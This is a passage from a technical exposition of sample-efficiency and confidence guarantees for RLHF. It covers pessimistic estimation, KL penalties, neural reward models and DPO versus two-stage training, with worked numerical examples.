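Zhu and colleagues simulated the problem with n between 10 and 500, running 100 trials at each sample size. The estimation error in the Σ norm shrank as n grew. The greedy policy did not improve, but the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy fell towards zero. A radius of 26/√n would have kept the pessimistic policy at a₃ throughout that range, so the simulation presumably used a smaller one. Any penalty above about 1.5 on a₁ and a₂ is enough to avoid the mistake.

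### Data coverage and the reference vector

The factor √(c(π*)ᵀA⁻¹c(π*)) reflects how well the data cover the difference between the best policy and the baseline. If only one pair of responses informs that difference, and it receives a share w of the labels, the factor is 1/√w when λ = 0, as it was for the error on a single pair in the previous section. With a share of 1%, 100 times as many labels are needed as when every label is on that pair.

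The bound also holds when any other policy replaces π* on both sides. If the data cover the best policy badly but a fairly good one well, the pessimistic policy is provably almost as good as the fairly good one. For the greedy policy, a similar argument bounds the suboptimality by β times the factor for the difference between π* and the greedy policy. Because the greedy policy isn't known in advance, a guarantee for greedy training requires labels that are informative about the difference between π* and everything the policy might choose.

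Zhu and colleagues illustrate the reference vector v with the two responses from the first section, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing these responses leaves the first weight undetermined because their first features are equal. With v = 0, the coverage factor for the first response is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), which is about 10 for λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ approaches 0. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the first weight, which doesn't affect the choice between the two responses, and the factor falls to 1/√(1 + λ), which is never above 1.

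Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. This works badly in their own four-response problem, where the most common response is a₂, which appears in every comparison. With v set to the features of a₂, a₂ has no penalty, a₁ has a small one, and a₃ and a₄ have penalties of at least 26. The pessimistic policy then picks a₁ or a₂ for every n, and loses at least 1.0 even when the single label is correct. The theorem still holds, but its coverage factor is now about √n, which cancels the shrinking radius. Zhu and colleagues' remark that subtracting a constant vector doesn't change the policy is true of a greedy policy, but the pessimistic policy can change completely because its penalty depends on v.

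The labels in this problem establish well how a₁ compares with a₂ and, through the shared feature, how a₄ compares with a₃, but only one label connects the two pairs. Pessimism ranks responses reliably within a pair, but the baseline determines which pair it chooses from. With v = 0, it happens to choose from the right pair. If the true weights were (1, 0.1, −1.1), a₁ would be the best response, and the same pessimistic policy would lose at least 1.0 every time, while the greedy policy would still lose about 0.27 on average. Assuming good coverage amounts to assuming that no such gap in the data separates the best policy from the baseline.

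A natural baseline for a language model is the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses. The guarantee is then about improvement over the reference policy, and it is strong if the labels are informative about how the best policy differs from the reference.

### Could another method do better?

For problems with a coverage factor of at most Λ when v = 0, the pessimistic bound is of order Λ√(d/n)/γ, ignoring the confidence level. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a suboptimality below order Λ√(d/n) across this class.

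The construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each, a₁, a₂ and a₃. Most labels compare a₂ with a₃, and a fraction 2/Λ² compare a₁ with a₃. For each prompt, a₁ is either better or worse than a₂ by a small amount Δ. About 6n/(dΛ²) labels per prompt involve a₁, so its estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.8Λ√(d/n). If Δ is about that size, every method will choose the wrong response for a constant fraction of the prompts, and each wrong choice lowers the reward on that prompt by Δ.

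The two bounds match in Λ, d and n but not in the reward range. All rewards in the lower bound's construction are close to zero, where labels are most informative, so the lower bound contains no factor of 1/γ. This analysis leaves open whether a policy can avoid the exponential factor in the upper bound. The theorem also requires n only to be at least of order dΛ², but its proof limits Δ to 1/(6d), which needs n of order d³Λ².

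The match also does not show that pessimism beats greedy training in general. A greedy policy achieves the same rate on the problems in this construction, because it loses at most the error in the estimated differences. The evidence that pessimism can do better comes from the four-response example, which also shows that pessimism depends on the baseline. An analyst cannot calculate Λ for a real dataset without knowing the best policy.

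### Does a Kullback-Leibler penalty do the same work?

RLHF practitioners rarely compute lower confidence bounds. Instead, they subtract from the reward τ times the policy's divergence from the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues say that their analysis "supplies a theoretical rationale" for this penalty, because the penalty keeps the policy close to the data, but they do not prove that it provides the same guarantees as pessimism.

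Part of the case for the penalty follows from a result in Tang, Chen and He (2026), *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Suppose the reward model has root-mean-square error ε on the responses in its training data. Then its error in the average reward of a policy π is at most ε times

√(1 + χ²),

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the variance, over the training data, of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the data's. This coefficient measures coverage in terms of probabilities instead of features.

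If the reference policy generated the training responses, the penalty limits the coefficient. When fitted rewards for a prompt span a range R, a standard inequality for bounded variables shows that the coefficient for the exact solution of the penalised objective is at most cosh(R/(2τ)). With R = 1 and τ = 0.5, this bound is 1.5, so the policy can hardly amplify the reward model's errors, but with τ = 0.1 it is 74. Because the bound grows exponentially with R/τ, a few extreme outliers in the fitted rewards can weaken the protection by making R large.

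A small Kullback-Leibler divergence alone would not be enough. If the reference policy gives a response probability 10⁻¹⁰ and the trained policy gives it 1%, the divergence is only about 0.17, because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, but the coverage coefficient is 1,000. The penalised objective produces such a policy if the response's fitted reward exceeds the others' rewards by about 18τ, or 1.8 when τ = 0.1.

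The penalty also makes small reward errors less costly. For a given prompt, let D be the difference between the largest and the smallest error of the reward model over all responses. By the form of the exact solution and Hoeffding's lemma, the trained policy's value on the penalised objective falls short of the best possible by at most

D²/(8τ).

With τ = 0.5 and D = 0.2, the shortfall is at most 0.01, whereas a greedy policy could lose up to 0.2 in reward. Because the shortfall is quadratic in D, it shrinks like 1/n if D shrinks like 1/√n. However, the guarantee applies to the penalised objective, and the policy that maximises that objective may fall well short of the highest true reward.

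Neither argument helps when the labels leave an important direction uncertain. In the four-response problem, suppose the reference policy gives each response probability 1/4, and let τ = 1. After the unlucky label, D is 2.36 for every large n. The trained policy puts 80% of its probability on a₁ and a₂, and its average true reward is −0.74, compared with −0.45 for the reference policy. Training therefore made the policy worse, and more labels of the same kind would not change that.

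Unlike a Kullback-Leibler penalty, a pessimistic penalty depends on the labels. If annotators labelled a thousand more comparisons between a₂ and a₃, the pessimistic penalty on a₂ would nearly vanish, but the Kullback-Leibler penalty would not change unless the developers lowered τ. The Kullback-Leibler penalty can also be too strict. If the reference policy produces responses as often as they occur in this dataset, it never produces a₄, so any policy that does has infinite divergence from it. Pessimism with v = 0 eventually finds a₄, because the labels on a₁ and a₂ determine the value of the feature that makes a₄ better than a₃.

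So the penalty only partly replaces pessimism. It works best when the compared responses came from the reference policy, the fitted rewards have a moderate range and τ is not too small. Developers could also combine the two methods by using a lower confidence bound as the reward in the penalised objective.

### Faster rates when one response is clearly best

The 1/√n rate describes the worst case, in which the gap between the best response and the others shrinks as the data grow. For a fixed problem, the policy is optimal once the estimates rank the best response first. Chen and Tan (2024) show in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* that the expected suboptimality for a fixed problem falls exponentially in n.

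Suppose the reward gap between two responses is 0.5 and annotators compare them n times. The better response wins each comparison with probability 0.622. By a Chernoff bound, the probability that it fails to win a majority is at most exp(−0.031n), which is 4.5% for 100 labels and about 2 in 10 million for 500. The exponent grows by about the squared gap divided by 8 for each label, so a gap of 0.05 requires about 100 times as many labels for the same bound.

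Chen and Tan's algorithm extends this to linear rewards with finitely many prompts and responses:

1. For each labelled pair, compute the fraction of comparisons that each response won. Clip it to the range that the known bound on rewards allows, so that unanimous labels do not give infinite estimates.
2. Convert the fraction to log-odds, which estimates the reward difference.
3. To compare any two responses, write their feature difference as a weighted sum of feature differences from labelled pairs, choosing the weights that minimise a proxy for the variance.
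4. Add up the log-odds with those weights, and pick the response that beats all others for the same prompt.

Let c be the feature difference between a response and the best response to the same prompt. The smallest variance proxy is cᵀΣ⁻¹c, the square of the coverage factor for that comparison. Chen and Tan divide it by the squared reward gap and define the hardness H as the largest such ratio over all prompts and all inferior responses. For sufficiently large n, the expected suboptimality is at most

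exp(−n/(CH)),

where C depends on the bound on rewards.

They also prove that the exponent is of the right order. For each problem whose hardest comparison is at least four times as hard as any other, there is a second problem with hardness between H and 8H such that every method's expected suboptimality, summed over the two problems, is at least exp(−n/(C'H)), where C' is another constant. If the feature difference between some two responses to a prompt is not a combination of labelled feature differences, there are two problems such that no method can solve both, even with unlimited labels.

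The algorithm is not pessimistic. It acts greedily on its own estimates, which is safe because the theorem assumes that the proportions of comparisons are fixed and that the labels inform every difference between responses to the same prompt. The pessimistic guarantee requires coverage of only the best policy. In the four-response problem, the proportions are not fixed. The comparison of a₁ with a₄ depends on a single label, so H grows in proportion to n and the exponential bound never falls.

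Chen and Tan say they did not adapt pessimistic maximum likelihood because its guarantee fails with probability δ. An exponentially small expected loss would therefore require an exponentially small δ, and choosing δ correctly requires knowing H. Their own algorithm also has a worst-case expected loss of order 1/√n, slightly better than the √(log n/n) they derive from Zhu and colleagues' bound.

The exponential rate seems less useful for language models than it sounds, because the smallest gap over all prompts can determine H, and many prompts have several answers that are almost equally good. If two paraphrases have rewards 0.01 apart, H would be 10,000 even if annotators used every label to compare them. Choosing the wrong paraphrase would lower the reward by only 0.01, but the exponential bound doesn't apply until n is large enough to distinguish them.

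### Bounds for the whole pipeline

The results above treat the policy as the exact maximiser of some objective. In practice, developers train it on a finite set of prompts, with sampled responses and an iterative algorithm. Two papers from early 2026 analyse these further sources of error.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the penalised objective with a linear reward and policies proportional to π_ref · exp(θᵀφ). They assume that the true reward is available during training, so their analysis uses no preference labels and n is the number of prompts. The true weights θ* are then optimal for each prompt separately. Because the reward has no noise, a finite number of prompts identifies θ* exactly with high probability if the policy's features vary enough in every direction.

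Their main theorem weakens the coverage requirement. Each feature vector may have a part outside the directions that the training prompts cover, as long as the length of that part shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. They then use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when one training example changes. If replacing one prompt barely affects the trained policy's value on any prompt, the policy must perform about as well on new prompts as on the training prompts. The resulting suboptimality is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

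This bound grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of directions the prompts cover, although Li and colleagues describe it as free of the dimension. Its constant contains the reciprocal of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the feature covariance, and when features have bounded length, that eigenvalue is at most a constant divided by the number of covered directions.

They also bound the error from incomplete optimisation. After T steps, this error is at most of order T^(−1/4) for gradient ascent on all prompts at once, and T^(−1/8) for the stochastic version, which uses one prompt per step. To match the statistical error, the first method needs about n² steps and the second about n⁴. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ steps, far too many for the result to describe actual training runs. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the suboptimality did scale like 1/√n.

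Li and colleagues conclude that RLHF can learn policies that generalise from limited feedback. Their theorem supports this for limited prompts but does not address limited preference labels, because it assumes the reward model has no error.

Tang and colleagues include that error. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the gap between the objective developers measure in training and the true objective by a sum of three terms.

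The sampling error comes from using n prompts and K responses per prompt. For a policy fixed in advance, it is at most

(1 + 2τb) · ( √(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK)) ),

where b is a clipping threshold explained below. With τ = 0.1, b = 5, δ = 0.05, 1,000 prompts and four responses each, this is 0.14. Sixteen responses per prompt reduce it to 0.12, and even unlimited responses leave 0.09, whereas 4,000 prompts with four responses each bring it down to 0.07. To cover a policy that depends on the sampled prompts, Tang and colleagues use PAC-Bayes methods, which add a charge for how far training moves the policy's parameters from a prior distribution.

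The second part is the reward shift, which is at most the coverage coefficient times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. With an error of 0.05 and a coefficient of 10, the average reward could be wrong by as much as 0.5, half the scale. Tang and colleagues split the coefficient into one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. They acknowledge that this error usually cannot be measured directly from preference labels. One reason is that the labels leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, which counts as error here although it does not harm the policy.

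The last part comes from clipping. Developers estimate the Kullback-Leibler penalty from the log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each sampled response, and often clip that log-ratio to between −b and b so that rare responses don't dominate the estimate. A small b reduces the sampling error but changes the objective, and more data do not remove the resulting bias.

A small gap between the measured and true objectives means that developers know how good their policy is, but the policy may still be poor. One can bound its suboptimality on the penalised objective by applying the result to both the trained policy and the best one and adding the two gaps, so the bound includes the coverage coefficients of both policies. The trained policy's coefficient enters through the last bracket of the earlier decomposition, which a pessimistic rule makes harmless. Tang and colleagues analyse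 policies trained on the fitted reward itself, so this coefficient stays in the bound.

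## What guarantees remain when the reward model is a neural network?

The confidence ellipsoid requires fixed features, but the features change when developers train the whole network. Zhu and colleagues list valid confidence bounds for slowly changing features as an open problem. For a general network, the theory still bounds the error in preference probabilities and reward differences but no longer gives useful bounds on the weights.

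### Why the ellipsoid argument fails

Let θ now stand for all the weights of the network, and let f_i(θ) be the reward difference that the network assigns to labelled pair i. The Hessian of the average loss is

(1/n) Σ_i [ σ'(f_i) ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ − (y_i − σ(f_i)) ∇²f_i ].

For a linear reward, ∇f_i is the feature difference x_i and the second term is zero. For a network, the second term depends on the labels and can have either sign, so the loss need not be convex. The gradients ∇f_i also change with θ, so no single matrix Σ describes the information in the labels.

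Different weights can also produce the same reward function. In a tiny network with one input feature u and reward w₁w₂u, the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give the reward −u, so no number of labels can distinguish them.

Developers could apply the linear lemma to the last layer of a neural reward model by splitting the data. They would train the features on half of the labels, freeze them, and fit only the last layer on the other half. The lemma then holds for the second half, provided that the true reward is linear in the frozen features. Using the same labels for both steps would violate the lemma's requirement that the feature differences not depend on the labels used to fit the last layer.

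### A curvature term that does not vanish

Zhu and colleagues' Theorem A.2 extends the ellipsoid to smooth nonlinear rewards. It assumes that, for all weights of length at most B, the reward is at most α₀ in absolute value, its gradient has length at most α₁, and its Hessian has norm at most α₂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_A ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B) B² ).

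The matrix Σ inside A is now the average of ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ at the true weights, and γ is the slope of the logistic function at 2α₀. If the reward is linear, α₂ = 0 and the theorem reduces to the earlier lemma. Otherwise, the terms with α₂ remain however large n is.

Even slight curvature makes these terms large. Let α₀ = α₁ = B = 1, so γ = 0.105. With α₂ = 0.01, the reward's gradient changes by at most 0.02 over the whole set of weights, so the reward is almost linear. Tracing the constants through the proof, with λ = 0 and unlimited labels, gives an error bound of about 1.2. The assumptions alone limit the error to 4, and the theorem doesn't improve on that limit once α₂ exceeds about 0.11.

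Part of the remaining term comes from the proof, which assumes every label is as surprising as possible, although surprises average out at the true weights. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to obtain a bound that vanishes. No such bound can hold in this norm under their assumptions alone. In the tiny network with true weights (1, −1), the gradient of the reward difference is (−1, 1)x. If training returns (−1, 1), the error vector is (−2, 2), and its Σ norm is 4 when every pair has x = 1, even though the two networks assign the same reward to every response. It therefore makes more sense to measure the error in the reward function than in the weights.

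### Keeping every reward function that fits

The likelihood-ratio sets for linear rewards suggest a solution, because their central argument never uses linearity. Suppose a class contains N reward functions, one of which is the true reward r*. For any fixed r, the likelihood ratio exp(ℓ(r) − ℓ(r*)) has an expected value of 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that r beats the truth by log(N/δ) or more is at most δ/N. Adding up these probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no function in the class does so. The confidence set

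{ r : ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − log(N/δ) }

therefore contains r*, where r̂ is the maximum likelihood estimate. With Ville's inequality in place of Markov's, the same threshold works at all sample sizes simultaneously and for adaptively chosen pairs.

The class can be large because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of N. At 95% confidence, it is 16.8 for a million functions and 30.6 for a trillion.

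### From likelihood to preference probabilities

A confidence set is useful only if the functions in it resemble the truth. For labelled pair i, let p_i be the probability that r assigns to the first response winning, and p*_i the true probability. Define the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions as

h_i² = (√p_i − √p*_i)² + (√(1 − p_i) − √(1 − p*_i))².

The square root of the likelihood ratio for one label has expected value

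√(p_i p*_i) + √((1 − p_i)(1 − p*_i)) = 1 − h_i²/2.

Over n labels, the expected value of exp(½(ℓ(r) − ℓ(r*))) is therefore at most exp(−½ Σ h_i²). Applying Markov's inequality to each of the N functions gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all r in the class,

Σ h_i² ≤ ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r) + 2 log(N/δ).

For the maximum likelihood estimate, ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r̂) is at most zero. Since h_i² is never smaller than (p_i − p*_i)², it follows that

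Σ (p̂_i − p*_i)² ≤ 2 log(N/δ).

For the other functions in the confidence set, the 2 becomes a 3. With a million candidate functions, 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the root-mean-square error of the maximum likelihood probabilities is at most 0.058. If training stops with a log-likelihood c below the maximum, the bound grows by c. The guarantee therefore still holds when training is imperfect, but developers usually can't calculate c for a neural network.

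### From probabilities to reward differences

Over the allowed reward range, the logistic function has slope at least γ, so an error in a reward difference is at most 1/γ times the error in the probability. Squaring gives

Σ (ẑ_i − z*_i)² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/γ²,

where ẑ_i and z*_i are the fitted and true reward differences.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this approach for rewards between 0 and 1 in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. Their Lemma 5 bounds the sum by 2e·log(N/δ), but the constant is too small because of two errors. The slope is at least 1/(2e), and the proof divides the squared error by the slope instead of the squared slope, which gives a factor of 2e (about 5.4) instead of 4e² (about 30). Lemma 3, on probabilities, also has log(N/δ) where the argument above gives 2 log(N/δ), because its proof drops a square root. Correcting both errors gives a bound of 8e²·log(N/δ),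 where 8e² is about 59.

A small example shows that the printed constant is too small. Suppose the class has two reward functions. The true one gives two responses equal rewards, and the other gives the first response 0.15 more. After 1,000 labels on this pair, the wrong function has the higher likelihood about 12% of the time, and its summed squared error is 22.5. For N = 2 and δ = 0.05, Lemma 5 implies that the sum exceeds 20.1 at most 5% of the time. The correction changes the constants in Wu and colleagues' later theorems but not how their bounds depend on n, N or δ.

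For large reward ranges, it is better to go directly from Hellinger distance to reward differences. Write p = sin²ω for an angle ω between 0 and 90 degrees, measured in radians. The Hellinger distance between two probabilities is then 2 sin(|ω − ω*|/2), and ω changes with the reward difference z at rate ½√σ'(z). This rate is at least ½√γ, and together these facts give h_i² ≥ 0.2γ(z_i − z*_i)². The bound becomes

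Σ (ẑ_i − z*_i)² ≤ 10 log(N/δ)/γ.

The table compares the factors that multiply log(N/δ) in the two bounds.

| Largest reward difference | Through probabilities, 2/γ² | Through Hellinger distance, 10/γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 51 |
| 2 | 181 | 95 |
| 5 | 45,000 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 970 million | 220,000 |

The second factor of 1/γ is therefore avoidable for general reward classes too. The first remains, as it does for linear rewards.

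### Covering and bracketing numbers

A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so N is infinite. But reward functions that make almost identical predictions do not need separate treatment. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them on every possible reward difference. Changing a reward difference by ε changes the log-likelihood of one label by at most ε, so n labels change it by at most nε. Choosing ε = 1/n keeps this total below 1, and the threshold for the confidence set becomes

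log(N(1/n)/δ) + 1.

The bound on the squared errors changes in the same way, with a constant about twice as large. Wu and colleagues state their results for a finite class and note that standard covering arguments extend them to infinite classes.

For linear rewards with weights of length at most B and features of length at most L, log N(1/n) is at most d · log(1 + 4LBn). In the earlier example with two features and 1,000 labels, the threshold is 20.6, close to the radius of 20.2 from the averaging argument. The covering argument is only slightly looser in this case, and it also works for nonlinear classes.

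Suppose a network has W trainable weights, their vector has length at most B, and moving that vector by one unit changes any reward difference by at most K. Then log N(1/n) is at most W · log(1 + 2BKn). For a network with 7 billion trainable weights, a confidence-set threshold based on this bound would normally be in the billions. A model that gives every response the same reward has a log-likelihood of −0.69 per label. With a million labels, its total log-likelihood is at most 690,000 below the maximum, so the confidence set would include it. A bound based on counting weights is useless unless the labels outnumber the weights several times over. The true covering number may be much smaller, because many weight settings give nearly the same reward, but a useful guarantee requires proving this.

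Bracketing numbers help when small changes in the reward can cause large changes in the log-likelihood, as with the probit link in its tails. A bracket is a pair of functions that bound a group of probability models from below and above. The upper function u gives each label at least as much probability as any model in the group does, and its values for the two labels may add up to slightly more than 1, say 1 + ε. Over n labels, the expected ratio of u's likelihood to the true model's is at most (1 + ε)ⁿ, or about e when ε = 1/n. No model in the group has a higher likelihood than u, so an upper bound on u's likelihood ratio applies to all of them. The number of brackets then replaces N, and the proof needs no limit on how fast the log-likelihood changes with the reward.

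### Rates for deep networks

To turn a covering bound into a rate, one has to say how well a network of a given size can represent the true reward. Suppose the reward depends on D inputs and has s bounded derivatives. Standard approximation theory shows that a suitable deep network with W weights can represent it to within about W^(−s/D). The estimation error over the labelled pairs is about W/n, so, ignoring logarithms and holding the reward range fixed, the mean squared error in reward differences is of order

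W^(−2s/D) + W/n.

The best choice is W of order n^(D/(2s+D)), which gives a mean squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s+D)).

With s = 2 and D = 4, this rate is 1/√n, so halving the root-mean-square error requires 16 times as many labels. With s = 2 and 768 inputs, even halving the mean squared error would require 2¹⁹³ times as many. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why a reward model learns from a realistic number of labels. Getting a useful rate also requires assuming that the reward depends on few directions of the input, or that pretraining has produced features of which the reward is a simple function. The guarantee also requires a network of the right size, bounded rewards, and training that nearly maximizes the likelihood.

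### Intervals for individual rewards

These bounds control average errors, but a user may want a confidence interval for one reward difference. The Wald formula extends to a network if the gradient of that difference, evaluated at the fitted weights, replaces the feature difference c. The resulting interval can be valid even when the weights are not unique. In the tiny network, only the product w₁w₂ affects the reward, so H has no inverse, but its pseudo-inverse gives the usual interval for the reward difference.

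This extension requires the network to be nearly linear in its weights over the range of plausible estimates. Training must also reach a suitable maximum, and there must be many more labels than directions in which the weights affect the reward. Liu and colleagues note that methods for choosing informative comparisons often use such local approximations, but that researchers have not fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks.

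Confidence intervals can sometimes be justified without a concave likelihood. Liu and colleagues describe models in which an annotator's reliability multiplies the reward difference. When both the reliability and the reward are unknown, the log-likelihood is not concave, even if the reward is linear. The 2025 analysis of heterogeneous human feedback mentioned earlier still obtains asymptotically normal estimates. That result applies to models with a limited number of parameters, so it does not justify a Wald interval for a network with billions of weights.

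### The policy trained on a general reward model

An average error bound can be enough for the penalised objective. Wu and colleagues consider the policy that exactly maximises this objective for the fitted reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, their argument has three steps:

1. The policy's shortfall on the true penalised objective is at most 1/τ times the mean squared error of the fitted reward, after removing a constant for each prompt. The mean is over responses from a policy whose reward lies between the fitted and the true one.
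2. That policy gives any response at most e^(1/τ) times its probability under the reference policy, so the reference policy's responses can replace its own at the cost of this factor.
3. A coverage constant C relates errors on pairs of reference responses to errors on the labelled pairs. If the reference policy generated both responses in every labelled pair, C = 1.

The shortfall is then of order log(N/δ)/n, without pessimism. The previous section's bound, D²/(8τ), used the largest error over all responses, which the labels may not control. Wu and colleagues' bound uses the average error but multiplies it by an exponential factor. With C = 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in reward differences, the shortfall is at most 0.15 for τ = 0.5. For τ = 0.1, the bound exceeds 2,000, which is too large to be informative. Wu and colleagues, whose own bound contains e^(2/τ), say it is unclear whether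 such factors are necessary.

Pessimism over the likelihood-based confidence set would also work in principle, but for a network it requires solving a difficult nonconvex problem for every policy, so the guarantee is hard to use.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the labels without fitting a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues derive it from the exact solution of the penalised objective,

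π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s, a)/τ) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = τ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + τ log Z(s).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from reward differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(a preferred to b) = σ( τ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − τ log(π(b|s)/π_ref(b|s)) ).

DPO chooses the policy that maximises the likelihood of the labels under this formula, so it is maximum likelihood estimation with the reward written as a policy log-ratio. In the first section's example, with τ = 0.5, training raised a response's probability from 1% to 36%. Its log-odds rose by 4, so the implied reward difference is 0.5 × 4 = 2, the same difference that produced the policy.

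Most of the guarantees carry over, with the class of policies taking the place of the class of rewards:

- The likelihood-based set contains the best policy with probability at least 1 − δ, if the class contains that policy, and the bound on preference probabilities holds with N counting policies.
- Bounds on reward differences also hold, but only if the log-ratios are bounded. If all labels on a pair favour a, the likelihood keeps rising as π(b|s) falls towards zero, whatever the value of τ.
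- When the policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) · exp(θᵀφ(s, a)/τ), the implied reward difference is θᵀx. The results for linear rewards then apply without change, and Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, note that the two methods have the same sample complexity.
- Wu and colleagues' policy bound applies too, because a DPO policy is the exact solution for its own implied reward, provided that those rewards have a range of at most 1.

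Data coverage still matters. Suppose a prompt has three responses and annotators compare only a and b. The DPO likelihood depends on the policy only through the ratio of π(a|s) to π(b|s), so a flexible policy could give the third response a probability of 1% or 99% without changing the likelihood. The KL penalty does not determine this probability, since DPO uses it to define the implied reward and does not subtract a separate penalty during training.

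### When the two methods differ

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods assuming unlimited labels and exact optimisation, and judge both by the true penalised objective. Which method does better depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the best policy.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Both are optimal | DPO is optimal, two-stage training may not be |
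| Policy class does not | Two-stage training finds the best policy in the class, DPO may not | Either may do better |

When the policy class is too small, DPO can do worse than two-stage training because it fits labels instead of maximising reward. Suppose three responses have rewards 3, 0 and 0, the reference policy is uniform, and τ = 1. The policy class contains only two policies, with probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). Their shortfalls on the penalised objective are 0.04 and 0.18, so two-stage training with the correct reward chooses the first. DPO with equal numbers of labels on all three pairs chooses the second. The first policy implies a 90% preference between the two bad responses, although their rewards are equal, and this greatly reduces the likelihood it assigns to the labels. This error hardly affects the policy's value, because the policy rarely gives either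 response.

When both classes are too small but can represent the same reward differences, the two methods produce equally good policies. Shi and colleagues show that an online version of DPO, which collects comparisons between responses from the current policy, can then do better than both. But it can't always close the gap caused by a policy class that is too small.

Experiments on a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters also tested these predictions, using another model's scores as the true reward. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the true reward was provided. Online DPO did better when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was mostly frozen. The experiments used three random seeds and one dataset family, so they illustrate the theory at small scale.

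With limited labels, the methods can differ even when both classes contain the right answer. A language model produces a response one token at a time, so its probability for an early token must reflect the rewards of all possible continuations, whereas a reward model only needs to score the complete response. DPO can therefore have to learn a more complicated function than the reward.

Shi and colleagues prove a gap between learning the reward and learning the DPO model in a task with two tokens and d features, where only k of the features affect the reward for the first token. They fix the weights for the second token at their true values. An estimator that searches over all sets of k features then learns the reward with a mean squared error of order k·log(d)/n over the labelled pairs. When n is at least of order d², no estimator of the DPO model can do better than order d/n in the same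 task.

The advantage may be modest, and it comes from exploiting sparsity, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that 4.2 to 7.5% of features matter in a fine-tuned reward model. With 4,096 features, k·log(d) is then about 35 to 62% of d, so the reduction is less than threefold before constants. Searching over all sets of k features is also infeasible at this size. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error bound of order √(k·log(d)/n). This is below d/n only when n is less than d²/(k·log(d)), which is outside the range where their lower bound for DPO applies, so their theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the practical estimator.

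In their experiments, with between 1,000 and 9,000 labels, separately trained reward models recovered preferences better than the rewards implied by DPO, and the gap was larger with fewer labels. These reward models used ordinary training, so the sparse estimators in the theorem cannot explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that DPO has to learn a more complicated function.

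## What changes when people rank several responses or compare whole trajectories?

The guarantees so far use labels that compare two responses to one prompt. Annotators can also rank several responses or, in tasks with many steps, compare two complete sequences of actions. The same likelihood methods apply to both kinds of label, but the comparisons within one ranking depend on each other, and the range of a sequence's reward can grow with its length.

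### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking of K responses as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of the K, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on, each time choosing a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If the ranking from best to worst is a₁, …, a_K, its probability is the product over j = 1, …, K of

e^r(s,a_j) / (e^r(s,a_j) + e^r(s,a_{j+1}) + … + e^r(s,a_K)).

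The last factor is always 1. With K = 2, only e^r(s,a₁)/(e^r(s,a₁) + e^r(s,a₂)) remains, which is the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The other two orders that place A above B are A, C, B and C, A, B, with probabilities 0.179 and 0.066. The three probabilities add up to 0.731, which is the Bradley-Terry probability for A and B alone. The same holds for every pair in a ranking of any length. This is because the noisy judge from the first section produces a Plackett-Luce ranking if it perceives each reward with an independent Gumbel error and sorts the responses by perceived quality. The order of A and B then depends only on their rewards and the errors on those two rewards.

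### The full likelihood and split pairs

An analyst can maximise the Plackett-Luce likelihood directly. An analyst can also split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit the Bradley-Terry model as if each pair had been labelled separately, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots with rankings from a vision-language model, notes that splitting keeps the data but discards the joint structure of the ranking.

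The pairs split from one ranking are dependent because they share the judge's errors. With three equally good responses, A beats both B and C in a third of rankings, whereas two independent labels would both favour A only a quarter of the time. Three independent labels would also form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A, or the reverse) a quarter of the time, which is impossible in a ranking.

The split estimator can converge to the true reward even when the pairs are dependent. The expected total loss is the sum of the pairs' expected losses, whether or not the pairs are independent. Each pair follows the Bradley-Terry model, so the true reward minimises each pair's expected loss and therefore the sum. Zhu and colleagues show this by writing the expected loss as an entropy plus a Kullback-Leibler divergence, an argument that also covers nonlinear rewards. Both estimators are therefore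 consistent for a linear reward if the pairs provide information about every direction of θ.

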